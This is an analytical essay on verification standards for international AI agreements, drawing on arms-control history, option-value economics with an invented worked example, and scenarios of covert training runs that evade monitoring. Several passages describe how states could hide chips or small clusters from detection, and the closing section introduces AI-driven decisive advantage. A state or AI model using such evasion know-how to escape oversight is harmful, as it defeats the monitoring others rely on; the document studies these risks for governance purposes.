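# The irreversibility argument for starting with strict AI verification standards

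## What a verification standard is, and the case for starting strict

Verification is the process by which each state in an international agreement assesses whether the others are complying. The term comes from arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union argued for decades about how closely each could watch the other's missiles and nuclear tests. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) because several groups have proposed agreements that would restrict the development of the most powerful AI systems. States negotiating such an agreement have to settle both what it forbids and how hard to look for cheating.

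The irreversibility argument is that states should start with close scrutiny, because they can relax it later if the danger proves small, whereas a loose start may let one state secretly build an AI system so powerful that the others cannot undo the damage.

### A reference case

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a simple version of such an agreement. The United States and China would agree that nobody under their jurisdiction may carry out an AI training run above a set amount of computation without declaring it in advance and opening it to monitoring. A training run is the long computation, usually spread over thousands of specialised chips, that turns data into a working AI model. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records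 of how they used their chips. A jointly governed technical body would compare those records with chip inventories and other evidence, and would request access when it found discrepancies. AI development would continue under the agreement, and each country would have warning of what the other was doing.

The limit is what the agreement forbids, which here is any run above the FLOP threshold that its operator has not declared and opened to monitoring. The verification standard is how small a violation the parties must be able to detect, how quickly, and with how much confidence, to count the agreement as verified. Either can change without the other. The United States and China could keep the same threshold whether they relied on satellite photographs and company reports or required on-site inspection, which would let people or instruments from the other side into their data centres.

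*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the monitors' task according to the ways a state could cheat. Monitors must check that declared runs were what their operators said they were. They must account for the use of every known data centre, in case an undeclared run was hidden among the permitted work. And they must rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. A standard that is strict about declared runs but lax about hidden sites is lax in practice, because a state that cheats will pick the route with the least risk of exposure.

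### Size, probability, time and false alarms

The smallest violation that monitors can find depends heavily on the physical traces it leaves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. It also reports that the research group Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate sites housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and it could trace 15.7 million chips to an owner without knowing where they all were. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require less computation. A small installation looks much like an ordinary building, and there are far more buildings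 of that size to check.

A standard also has to set a required probability of detection. For underground nuclear tests, scientists can calculate how likely a network is to register an explosion of a given size from the strength of the seismic signal, the background noise and the distance to each station. Allan Krass explained this in *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But scientists cannot calculate how high the probability needs to be. Someone who wants assurance may demand 90 per cent, while someone who thinks mainly about deterrence may reckon that a 30 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter a government.

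The lower figure is easier to defend for nuclear tests than for AI. If each test independently has a 30 per cent chance of being detected, a series of five will go undetected only about 17 per cent of the time. But a covert breakout, meaning a secret violation that produces a forbidden AI capability before others detect it and respond, might take only one successful training run. Monitors have more than one chance to notice a run that lasts for weeks, but they have to notice it before it ends.

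That makes time to detection part of the standard. Daley observes that if monitors discover a prohibited run only after its operator has trained and copied the model, they learn what happened but get no warning. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes four moments that may be far apart: the inspected state acts, it hands over a commitment (a kind of sealed record) about what it did, the other side becomes able to check the claim, and any enforcement follows. The checking state generally wants short gaps between these moments, but the inspected state often wants long ones, because delaying access to sensitive data eases its worries about espionage.

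The risk of false alarms is an argument against strict standards. With any given set of instruments, monitors who lower their threshold for suspicion will catch more violations but also accuse more innocent sites. This trade-off is awkward for AI computing, because the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Verification is supposed to build confidence as well as deter cheating, and Krass warned that too much emphasis on guaranteed detection would create so many ambiguities and suspicions that it would destroy that confidence.

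A strict standard requires more detection than would be right if everyone knew the true danger, and a lax standard requires less. Nobody can be certain at the signing which kind they have chosen. Starting strict means picking a standard that will probably turn out to be more demanding than necessary.

### Adequate and effective verification

American officials faced the same choice over Soviet missiles. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that their specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty that nobody could attain. They spoke instead of the "adequacy" of verification and graded their confidence in it from high to very low.

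Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty was adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk, or that affected the strategic balance, in time for the United States to respond effectively. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, used this test to defend SALT II, the 1979 treaty on strategic nuclear arms. He said the Soviet Union faced a "double bind", because cheating small enough to escape notice would have no military significance and hardly be worth the political risk, while the United States would detect more serious cheating in time to respond.

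Critics disliked the tolerance this implied. Some held that every violation counts, because a government that overlooks small breaches loses credibility when it objects to large ones. Others presumed that Moscow was cheating and wanted proof that it was not, which no monitoring system can supply. The Reagan administration moved towards the critics and replaced "adequate" with "effective". *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, described this as a more stringent test that emphasized on-site inspection. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, wanted provisions that would detect real threats in good time and make ambiguous situations less likely.

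Krass thought the change from "adequate" to "effective" verification was little more than a symbolic break with earlier administrations, and later usage partly supports this view. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, told the Senate that effective verification meant being able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and so deny the other side its benefit. This is nearly the same as the old test of adequacy. In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker tightened the standard somewhat by adding that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. The physicist David Hafemeister, a former Senate committee staff member, records both statements in a note in *Presidential Report to the Congress*.

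After almost forty years of arms control, Krass concluded that a verification system could keep working only if its adequacy was judged by whether monitors would detect militarily significant violations in time for the other side to respond. In Krass's view, a rule that treated every violation as equally serious would aggravate political tensions and eventually collapse under them.

Someone still has to define what counts as significant. One proposal for ending the production of nuclear explosive material required a reasonable probability of detecting secret production equal to 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. Allowing even 1 per cent a year to go undetected would leave enough material for at least 1,000 nuclear weapons. Brown remarked that a president accused of calling this adequate would quite likely make the front page of the New York Times.

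Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, and that political actors have to decide how much certainty they want and how much money, time and security they will give up for it. They imagine a foolproof system that covers 80 per cent of a state's computing hardware. Whether the other 20 per cent is tolerable depends on why the states made the agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* similarly describes judging compliance as an essentially political step that follows the technical work of collecting and analysing data. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the United States asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, and both numbers were political.

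The older tests do not transfer easily to AI, though. Brown's double bind depended on existing arsenals being so large that a few hidden missiles would have changed nothing, while a force large enough to matter was hard to hide. Nobody yet knows how large a secret training run would have to be to matter. Perhaps a fairly modest one could yield a decisive advantage, meaning a lead that other states can no longer reverse or offset. A violation could then be large enough to matter but too small to detect, and the double bind would fail. Negotiators who adopt Krass's test for an AI agreement have to ensure that significant violations are caught in time without knowing which violations are significant.

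### The argument in five steps

The irreversibility argument is a proposal for how to choose a standard in that state of ignorance. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows today whether a covert breakout would give the violator a decisive advantage.
2. Evidence on this question will improve while the agreement is in force.
3. If the danger proves small, states can loosen a strict standard at tolerable cost.
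4. If the danger proves large, a lax standard may fail in a way that nobody can repair.
5. States should therefore start with a strict standard and loosen it as the evidence allows.

The advice is only to *start* strict because of premises 1 and 2. If states knew that a breakout would be decisive, they would want strict verification for as long as the agreement lasted. If they knew it would not be, they would have little reason to accept the intrusion. And if they expected to learn nothing, they could not expect to make a better-informed decision later, so they would have to weigh the two risks once and keep to that decision.

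The asymmetry is in premises 3 and 4. Starting too strict would mean losing money and secrets for some years, but the harm from starting too lax may be permanent. Economists use the term option value for the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open, and according to the argument, a strict start has more of it. Premise 4 covers both breakout and foreclosure, in which a lax start makes strict verification impossible later even though no one has yet broken out. This could happen if, for instance, too many chips have gone missing from the records for anyone to reconstruct where they are.

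The conclusion does not quite follow from the four premises. They cover only the choice between a strict agreement and a lax one, as if states could have either, and omit the possibility that negotiations fail and development continues without a verified limit. A government that expects its rival to refuse strict inspection could consistently accept all four premises and still settle for a lax standard.

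Premise 2 is also in some tension with the incentive to sign. Daley considers the US-China bargain most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead would last. A leading state that became convinced its lead was decisive would have no reason to warn its rival. The evidence states are supposed to use to choose a standard could therefore also persuade the leading state not to take part.

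### MIRI's case for cautious limits

The closest published version of this argument is in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The governance team at MIRI, a non-profit, has drafted an illustrative agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers must declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get approval in advance, and the governing body may monitor and pause them. A run at the 10^24 limit would cost around a million dollars and use less computation than went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier when MIRI was writing.

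MIRI chose such low numbers because nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the driver should brake hard. Delay makes the problem worse because the computation needed for a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year, and apparently faster in more recent data. Even at the threefold rate, a capability level that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take 10^24 in a little over four years.

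Most of the numbered premises have a counterpart here. The dangerous level is unknown, and setting a threshold too high may be an irreparable mistake. The parties can modify the thresholds as needed, and MIRI suggests that forecasts might become more reliable if a halt had effectively stopped progress in algorithms and data. MIRI also accepts that a threshold set too low would leave a huge amount of value unused, and calls even its own figures a gamble.

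But MIRI's argument is about limits, and applying it to verification standards needs separate support. A low limit prevents some AI systems from being built, while a strict verification standard mainly reduces secrecy, because it exposes each state's laboratories and data centres to a rival. States can agree to raise a FLOP threshold later, but they cannot take back what inspectors have learned. A strict standard also requires the other state's consent, whereas the driver in the fog can brake without anyone's permission.

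Setting cautious limits can even make strict verification harder. MIRI acknowledges that higher thresholds are easier to monitor but says it gave this little weight. Its draft would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100 chips, though it concedes that monitors probably cannot reliably find clusters that small. Such a cluster would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that someone might notice. But at the same rate per chip, 1,000 chips would get there in under two weeks, and 10,000 chips, about the smallest site that satellites reliably detect, would take a little over a day. States that adopted MIRI's limit without better ways to find hidden chips could have a very cautious limit but a lax standard for verifying it.

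## The option-value reasoning, with a worked example

The reasoning behind a strict start comes from environmental economics. Two papers examined how a government should decide whether to build on unspoiled land when nobody yet knows how much people will value that land later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, dealt with natural areas in general, while Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average, as cost-benefit analysts commonly do, will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

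### Quasi-option value and real options

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. A planner can develop a tract of land now or leave it alone and decide again in a second period. Development is permanent. The land's value if preserved (P) and its value if developed (D) are uncertain today, but the planner will know both by the second period.

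Developing now yields D in the second period, whatever the news. A planner who waits gets whichever of P and D turns out to be larger, so the expected second-period value of waiting is E[max(P, D)], where E means the average over all the possibilities. An analyst who uses only today's averages would value waiting at max(E[P], E[D]), the larger of the two averages. This is never higher than the true value, because a planner who waits can always ignore the news and choose the use with the better average. Arrow and Fisher called the difference, E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]), the quasi-option value.

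Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied to a critic who had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation. Quasi-option value is never negative, but the net benefit of preservation can be, and when it is, the planner should build at once. Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development that corrects the calculation of an analyst who has forgotten that more information is coming. An analyst who has already allowed for that information should not add the tax as well.

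Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a parallel theory for companies, known as real options, in a 1994 book. Pindyck (1990) observed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that firms mostly cannot get their money back from an investment but can often delay it. For example, a firm could build a widget factory today without knowing whether the price of widgets will rise or fall next year. Building now brings in a year's revenue but gives up the chance to stay out if the price falls. The opportunity to invest therefore resembles a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price.

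Fisher compares the two theories and concludes that the option to wait has value only if the decision-maker will learn something, and that the information has value only if the decision-maker can still act on it. An argument for starting strict therefore needs both its premise about learning (premise 2) and its premise about loosening (premise 3).

In these examples the irreversible mistake is to act. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) examines the opposite case, where the irreversible mistake is failing to act. An authority that controls pollution in a lake can let the pollution resume if it learns that the lake was never close to irreversible damage, but if it does nothing and the lake collapses, later controls will not bring the lake back. The irreversibility argument applies the same reasoning to AI, with strict verification in place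 of pollution controls.

### A two-period example

The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary units. They illustrate the logic and estimate nothing about real AI systems or real states.

Suppose an agreement runs for two periods, and in each one the parties apply either a strict or a lax standard. There is a probability p = 0.1 that a covert breakout would be decisive. Under a lax standard, a breakout succeeds with probability q = 0.2 in each period. A decisive breakout causes a loss of L = 1000 and ends the game, while a non-decisive one does no harm. A strict standard stops all breakouts but causes a loss of c per period. Between the periods, the parties learn whether a breakout would be decisive. The question is how high c can go before starting strict becomes a mistake.

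In the first case, foreclosure, parties that start lax have to stay lax even if they learn that the danger is real. The chance of at least one successful breakout over the two periods is 1 − (1 − q)² = q(2 − q) = 0.36. Multiplying this by the chance that a breakout is decisive and by the loss gives an expected loss of pq(2 − q)L = 36.

Parties that start strict pay c in the first period. With probability 0.9 they then learn that breakouts are harmless, and they loosen. With probability 0.1 they learn that breakouts are decisive, stay strict and pay c again. Their expected cost is c(1 + p), or 1.1c. Starting strict is therefore better when

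c(1 + p) < pq(2 − q)L,

which means c below 32.7.

Now suppose the parties learn nothing between the periods, so those that started strict don't know whether they can safely loosen. They can stay strict for a total loss of 2c, or loosen anyway and add an expected loss of pqL = 20 to the c from the first period. The expected loss from two lax periods is still 36. A strict start is now better only if 2c is less than 36, so c must be below 18.

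In the last case the parties do learn, and they can still tighten after a lax start. Starting lax exposes them to the first period's expected loss of 20. If the danger is real and no breakout has yet succeeded, which has probability p(1 − q) = 0.08, they switch to a strict standard and pay c. The lax start costs 20 + 0.08c in total, against 1.1c for the strict one. Rearranged, the condition for starting strict is

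c(1 + pq) < pqL,

which means c below 19.6.

| Highest c at which starting strict is better | A lax start forecloses strictness | The parties can still tighten |
|---|---|---|
| The parties learn nothing | 18 | 18 |
| The parties learn the truth between periods | 32.7 | 19.6 |

The ability to tighten changes the threshold only if the parties learn something, because otherwise they would have no new reason to use it. With learning, the change is large. If c = 25, the loss is 27.5 from a strict start and 36 from a lax start that forecloses strictness, so the parties should start strict. But if they can tighten later, the loss from a lax start is only 22, and they should start lax.

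The case of c = 25 also shows the difference between two measures that people often confuse. Under foreclosure, an analyst who ignored learning would think that the best plan beginning with a strict period was to loosen blindly afterwards, at a cost of 45. The true cost is 27.5, so the quasi-option value is 17.5. But a strict start is better than a lax one by only 36 − 27.5 = 8.5. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) makes this distinction in general terms. Quasi-option value is what learning adds if one preserves, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from preserving when one expects to learn. Fisher had treated the two as equivalent, but they differ when, as here, the analyst who ignores learning would have made the irreversible choice. Quasi-option value can also be positive when a strict start is the worse choice. At c = 40 it is still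 16, yet a strict start would cost 44 and a lax one 36.

### Where the extra value comes from

The threshold rises from 19.6 to 32.7 because the parties cannot tighten the standard after a lax start. A decisive breakout is permanent in every cell of the table, so its permanence does not explain the rise.

L already accounts for the finality of the loss, which the irreversibility argument usually emphasizes. If L were ten times larger, every threshold in the table would be ten times higher, including those for parties that learn nothing. The severity of a breakout is a good reason for strictness, but this reason comes from the larger expected loss and doesn't depend on keeping options open. Permanence itself counts slightly against strictness. Suppose a decisive breakout caused a loss of 1000, but the parties could then carry on and still had to guard against another. With learning and the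 ability to tighten, the threshold would be 20 instead of 19.6, because a breakout after a lax start would no longer end the need for verification.

Climate economists have found something similar. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes a model by Narain and Fisher in which a catastrophe may arrive at random and permanently reduce human welfare to zero. Pindyck notes that this uncertainty has a very limited effect, equivalent to a higher discount rate, because people who may not be around later give less weight to later costs and benefits.

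In their 1986 paper, Fisher and Hanemann trace the premium for early action to the same source as the example does. They call a period critical if the authority expects that, should it fail to act then, acting later could never be worthwhile, whatever it learns. The policy itself has to be irreversible. Lake trout could die out without making a period critical, if the trout matter little next to the authority's other aims and controls might still be worthwhile for other reasons. In a critical period, the prospect of learning always strengthens the case for acting. When the damage sets in only after a delay, so that the authority has another chance to act, the prospect of learning may strengthen or weaken the case for acting now. Fisher and Hanemann suspected that it would usually strengthen the case, but left the question to case studies.

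The option-value argument for strict verification therefore depends on how likely it is that the first years of an agreement are the last good chance to set up strict monitoring. If a lax start has probability f of ruling out strict monitoring later, the threshold in the example is (20 + 16f)/(1.02 + 0.08f). At f = 0.5, the threshold is 26.4, roughly midway between its values at f = 0 and f = 1.

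In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes one principle for irreversible harms, under which regulators who lack information should buy an option to prevent the harm later, and another for catastrophic harms, under which they should take special precautions against the worst case. The catastrophe principle rests partly on the difference between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. That difference matters here because nobody has real figures for p or q. Someone who wants strict verification mainly because a breakout would be terrible should defend it on the catastrophe principle, which would apply even if a lax standard were easy to tighten.

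### When the effect fails

The irreversibility effect is the result that expecting to learn more later favours the more reversible choice now. Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for all-or-nothing choices, or for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount of development. The example also offers only two choices, whereas real verification standards come in degrees, since the parties could aim to detect secret clusters of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chips. Hanemann (1989) warned in *Information and the concept of option value* that some of the conclusions need changing when planners can choose from a continuous range.

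In 1980, Larry Epstein supplied a general test for how expecting more news should affect a first-period choice, which Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. Let x be the first-period choice, and let J be the best expected result in the second period, given x and the decision-maker's beliefs at that point. A small increase in x adds an amount to J that depends on those beliefs. If that amount is a concave function of beliefs, news that pushes beliefs towards one extreme or the other lowers it on average, so a decision-maker who expects more news should choose a lower x or leave it unchanged. If it is convex, the decision-maker should choose a higher x or leave it unchanged. If it is neither, the test gives no answer.

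Narain and colleagues think the effect holds more widely than this suggests. They show that several conditions earlier economists called necessary are only sufficient, so the effect can hold even when one of them fails. One exception they accept is a saver who will later learn what return savings will earn. Saving more today keeps more options open, but a saver who cares a lot about keeping consumption steady has a reason to save less and spend more now, because they expect to invest more wisely later. Similarly, a government that wanted to spread its burdens evenly over time might accept less scrutiny today if it expected better evidence later. They regard this as a special case, since analysts normally add up costs and benefits over time.

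*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, gives a more intuitive condition for the effect, which holds if information is worth more to a decision-maker who has more flexibility. In the example, at c = 25, learning the truth is worth 17.5 to parties that started strict, 14 to parties that started lax and can still tighten, and nothing to parties that started lax and cannot. Learning therefore favours a strict start whether or not lax parties can tighten later, but if they can, the advantage is only 3.5, too little to make up for the cost.

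Work on climate change, the problem to which economists have most often applied the theory, indicates that an irreversible process and a prospect of learning are not enough to justify extra caution at the start. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, by Ulph and Ulph, shows that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his test cannot settle whether the prospect of better information is a reason to cut emissions harder now. Ulph and Ulph derived a sufficient condition of their own, then added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model. For most of the values they tried, a government that expected to learn more should have cut emissions *less* in the meantime. Many government advisers had assumed the opposite because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere so long.

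### Irreversible costs on the other side

Precautions can be irreversible too. Pindyck points out that a power company forced to install scrubbers on its chimneys cannot recover the money if acid rain turns out to be harmless. This gives governments a reason to wait for better evidence before they regulate, while the permanence of environmental damage gives them a reason to act sooner.

In Pindyck's basic model, a government can pay a sunk cost to end emissions of a pollutant whose harmfulness drifts unpredictably over time. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it would act once the harm reached a certain level. Because it cannot recover the cost, it should instead wait until the harm reaches that level multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is greater than 1 and falls as the future becomes more uncertain. If γ is 2, the government should wait until the harm is twice that level. More uncertainty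 therefore means a longer wait, which is the opposite of the irreversibility argument's conclusion. But that argument depends on the possibility that action will become useless after some point, which the model leaves out.

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines the two pressures together. A society that expects to learn may want to emit less to avoid permanent damage, or to invest less in pollution control to avoid buying equipment it turns out not to need. According to Pindyck, Kolstad had found in an earlier model that faster learning calls for lower emissions now if the policy has no sunk costs, but could call for either lower or higher emissions if some costs are sunk. Numerical studies of climate policy have since reached different conclusions about which pressure is stronger.

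The example assumes that the cost of a strict start, c, ends if the parties loosen. But it could continue through the second period whatever they decide, because a rival keeps the secrets its inspectors have learned. A strict start would then cost 2c, even if the parties learned that the danger is small. If a lax start forecloses strictness, the threshold falls from 32.7 to 18, the same as without any learning. If the parties can tighten after a lax start, the condition becomes 2c < 20 + 0.08c, and the threshold drops to 10.4. That is lower than the 18 for parties that expect to learn nothing, so the prospect of learning now favors starting lax.

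In his paper on irreversible and catastrophic harms, Sunstein warns that there are sometimes irreversible harms on all sides of a problem. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) adds that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs only one way. If a government delays an oil project by five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. Calling a harm irreversible therefore proves little unless we also say which later choices it removes.

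Sunstein describes another meaning of irreversibility, from environmental ethics: the loss of something qualitatively unlike whatever might replace it, such as a species. Permanent domination by one state could be a loss of this kind. If so, a single figure for L would leave out part of what people fear. But Sunstein says this conception is only a way of thinking about the loss and favours no particular policy, so it cannot replace the option-value calculation as a reason for starting strict.

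### Learning by waiting and learning by building

The example assumes that the parties learn the truth about breakouts on schedule, free of charge, and regardless of which standard they chose. All three assumptions are optimistic. If the evidence has only a 50% chance of arriving after a strict start, the threshold under foreclosure falls from 32.7 to 24.8. The choice of standard may also affect what anyone learns, which is a more awkward problem.

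In their 1985 paper, Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, where information arrives whether or not development goes ahead, from dependent learning, where only development can produce it. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of forest plants without felling the forest. But an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there are commercial quantities of oil off the California coast. The standard results on quasi-option value apply to independent learning. If learning is dependent, the case for at least some development becomes stronger.

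Economists have begun to apply this argument to AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may also cause harm, with society learning about the risks over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. This resembles starting strict and then loosening, although their model has a single society deciding how widely to use a technology, with no rival that might cheat.

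Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replies that such conclusions depend on how regulators learn. If they learn about harms only by watching people use AI, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner and lets regulators respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it later. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language account of this work, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without releasing AI into the market.

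If Gans is right about the evidence that matters for verification, a strict regime might never produce grounds for loosening it. The arithmetic is then the same as for sunk costs. Parties that start strict learn nothing and face a cost of 2c, while parties that start lax learn the truth. If parties that start lax can still tighten, the threshold is 10.4.

One reason to doubt that the objection is this strong is that the harms in Gans's argument become visible while there is still time to respond. A decisive breakout would become visible too late for that, and there might be no later chance to apply what we learned from it.

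The other is that the objection applies mainly to the limit on training, not to how strictly it is verified. The agreement Daley describes would still allow large training runs that were declared and monitored. Strict verification would not stop anyone from learning what the resulting models could do, and the monitors might learn more than they would under a lax standard. MIRI's draft would prohibit the most informative runs outright, but lax verification would still be a poor way to gather evidence, because the extra runs it let through would be secret and the states that most needed the results would be the last to hear of them. If the parties wanted that evidence, they would do better to permit some supervised experiments above the limit and verify them strictly.

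The safety of such experiments depends on how much has to be built before anyone learns anything. Fisher and Hanemann note that the critic they were answering had assumed that any development would reveal the whole truth, in which case a few exploratory wells would be enough. Perhaps a series of modest, closely watched training runs could show how quickly capabilities grow and how easily other states could catch up. But if the parties had to build a full-scale system to learn whether its owner would gain a decisive advantage, the experiment would create the danger they were trying to assess. They would then have to keep the strict standard without knowing whether they needed it, which in the example is worth doing only if c is below 18.

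## When a covert breakout could not be undone

Premise 4 of the irreversibility argument is that a lax standard may fail in a way that nobody can repair. A covert breakout would cause such a failure only if four things happened in turn: a state started a secret project, the project went undetected until it produced a capability that other states lacked, that capability gave the state a decisive advantage, and the other states could not reverse it. If any of these steps does not happen, the parties may still lose a good deal from a lax start, but they can recover.

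### Starting a project and keeping it secret

A government has a reason to cheat if it expects to gain more from a secret lead than it would lose if its rival found out. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two AI powers as a game in which either can secretly resume development. In an illustrative version, a government's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival fails to respond in time, and 1.0 if its rival finds out and both start racing. With these payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection makes cheating no better than complying. That is close to the 30 per cent that Krass thought might satisfy someone interested mainly in deterrence. But a government that cheated anyway, recklessly or because it misjudged the odds, would have a 68 per cent chance of success.

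Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, raises the possibility that both the United States and China would respond to the prospect of monitoring by setting aside some chips and recruiting a few top scientists for a secret project. The most detailed estimates of how much they could hide come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2040* has the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group expects the two countries to be able to trace 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario. It also estimates that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a reader who quotes the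 figure in the discussion of the group's follow-up post, *Plan A*.

A project with so few chips would be slow. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration that begins once AI can design better AI) would go six times slower with a tenth of the computing power, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the next tenfold cut slows it by the same factor, a process that takes one year at full scale would take 36 years with a hundredth of the computing power, with a range of 12 to 64 years. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's own estimate that a project using the untraced 1.5 per cent would take somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

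Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain about these estimates. Their scenario assumes that the parties soon become confident they can prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A violator that stole a frontier model would start its project from the frontier. The estimates also assume vigorous enforcement of something close to a strict standard. Under a lax standard, a state could hide more chips and so finish its project sooner, leaving monitors less time to detect it.

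The people involved may be harder to hide than the chips. Scher counts one or two thousand technical staff at the top AI companies, few enough for inspectors and intelligence agencies to track. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know and with the importance of what they know. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that, with several detection methods in use together, a violator is highly unlikely to be able to keep a dispersed training operation secret.

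MIRI has an interest in showing that its treaty would work, though Scher, who helped draft it, is more doubtful about finding small data centres and verifying a ban on research. Scher also points out that tracking researchers works only while most researchers are human. If AI systems do most of the work, a secret project needs fewer people, so fewer could reveal it.

### Breakout time

In nuclear policy, breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb after deciding to do so. For an AI agreement, it is the time from a state's decision to break the limit until it has the capability the limit is meant to prevent. This can be much longer than the time it takes to cross the limit. A large data centre could pass MIRI's threshold in a day or so without producing anything dangerous, if the threshold is as cautious as MIRI intends.

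Monitors give a useful warning only if they can detect a violation and other states can respond in less than the breakout time. Gan works through a case in which the follower is six months behind when the pause begins. If it cheats at once, it takes 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months, because both countries have been accumulating chips in the meantime, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. Monitors who take ten months to discover a violation would give two months' warning at the start of the pause, but a year later they would discover it only after the follower had overtaken the leader. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need just 4.4 months even at the start. The inputs are illustrative and come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, but the breakout time would shorten as the pause went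 on even with different inputs.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI propose letting existing AI chips go on running existing models, because this is worth a lot economically. They acknowledge that breakout time could then be a problem, since a country that broke the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly, leaving the others little time to stop it. If states instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. But they are optimistic that strong verification tools and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough even with the chips in place.

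They give no estimate of the breakout time to support this. Their optimism also depends on strong verification, so it does not reassure parties that start with lax standards.

A trained model is a file, so once it has been copied elsewhere, shutting down the data centre that produced it does not get rid of it, and detection comes too late to serve as a warning. Scher and colleagues argue that states would then have to control how AI systems are used as well as how they are trained, which would require more invasive measures. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring use difficult because monitors would need to know about every running copy. They see promise in keeping a model's weights inside one closely watched data centre, but that has to happen before anyone copies them. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences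 agreed in advance.

Detecting a breakout late would still have some value. A copied model does nothing until it runs on chips, and a government would need a great many chips for it to do the work of thousands of researchers. Rivals who learned of the model could try to cut off the supply of chips, strengthen their defences or resume their own programmes. How much this would help depends on how quickly the violator could turn its model into a decisive advantage.

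### The case that a lead would be decisive

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage great enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Most arguments that AI could confer such an advantage begin with AI research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes how, once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems, this feedback loop may accelerate progress.

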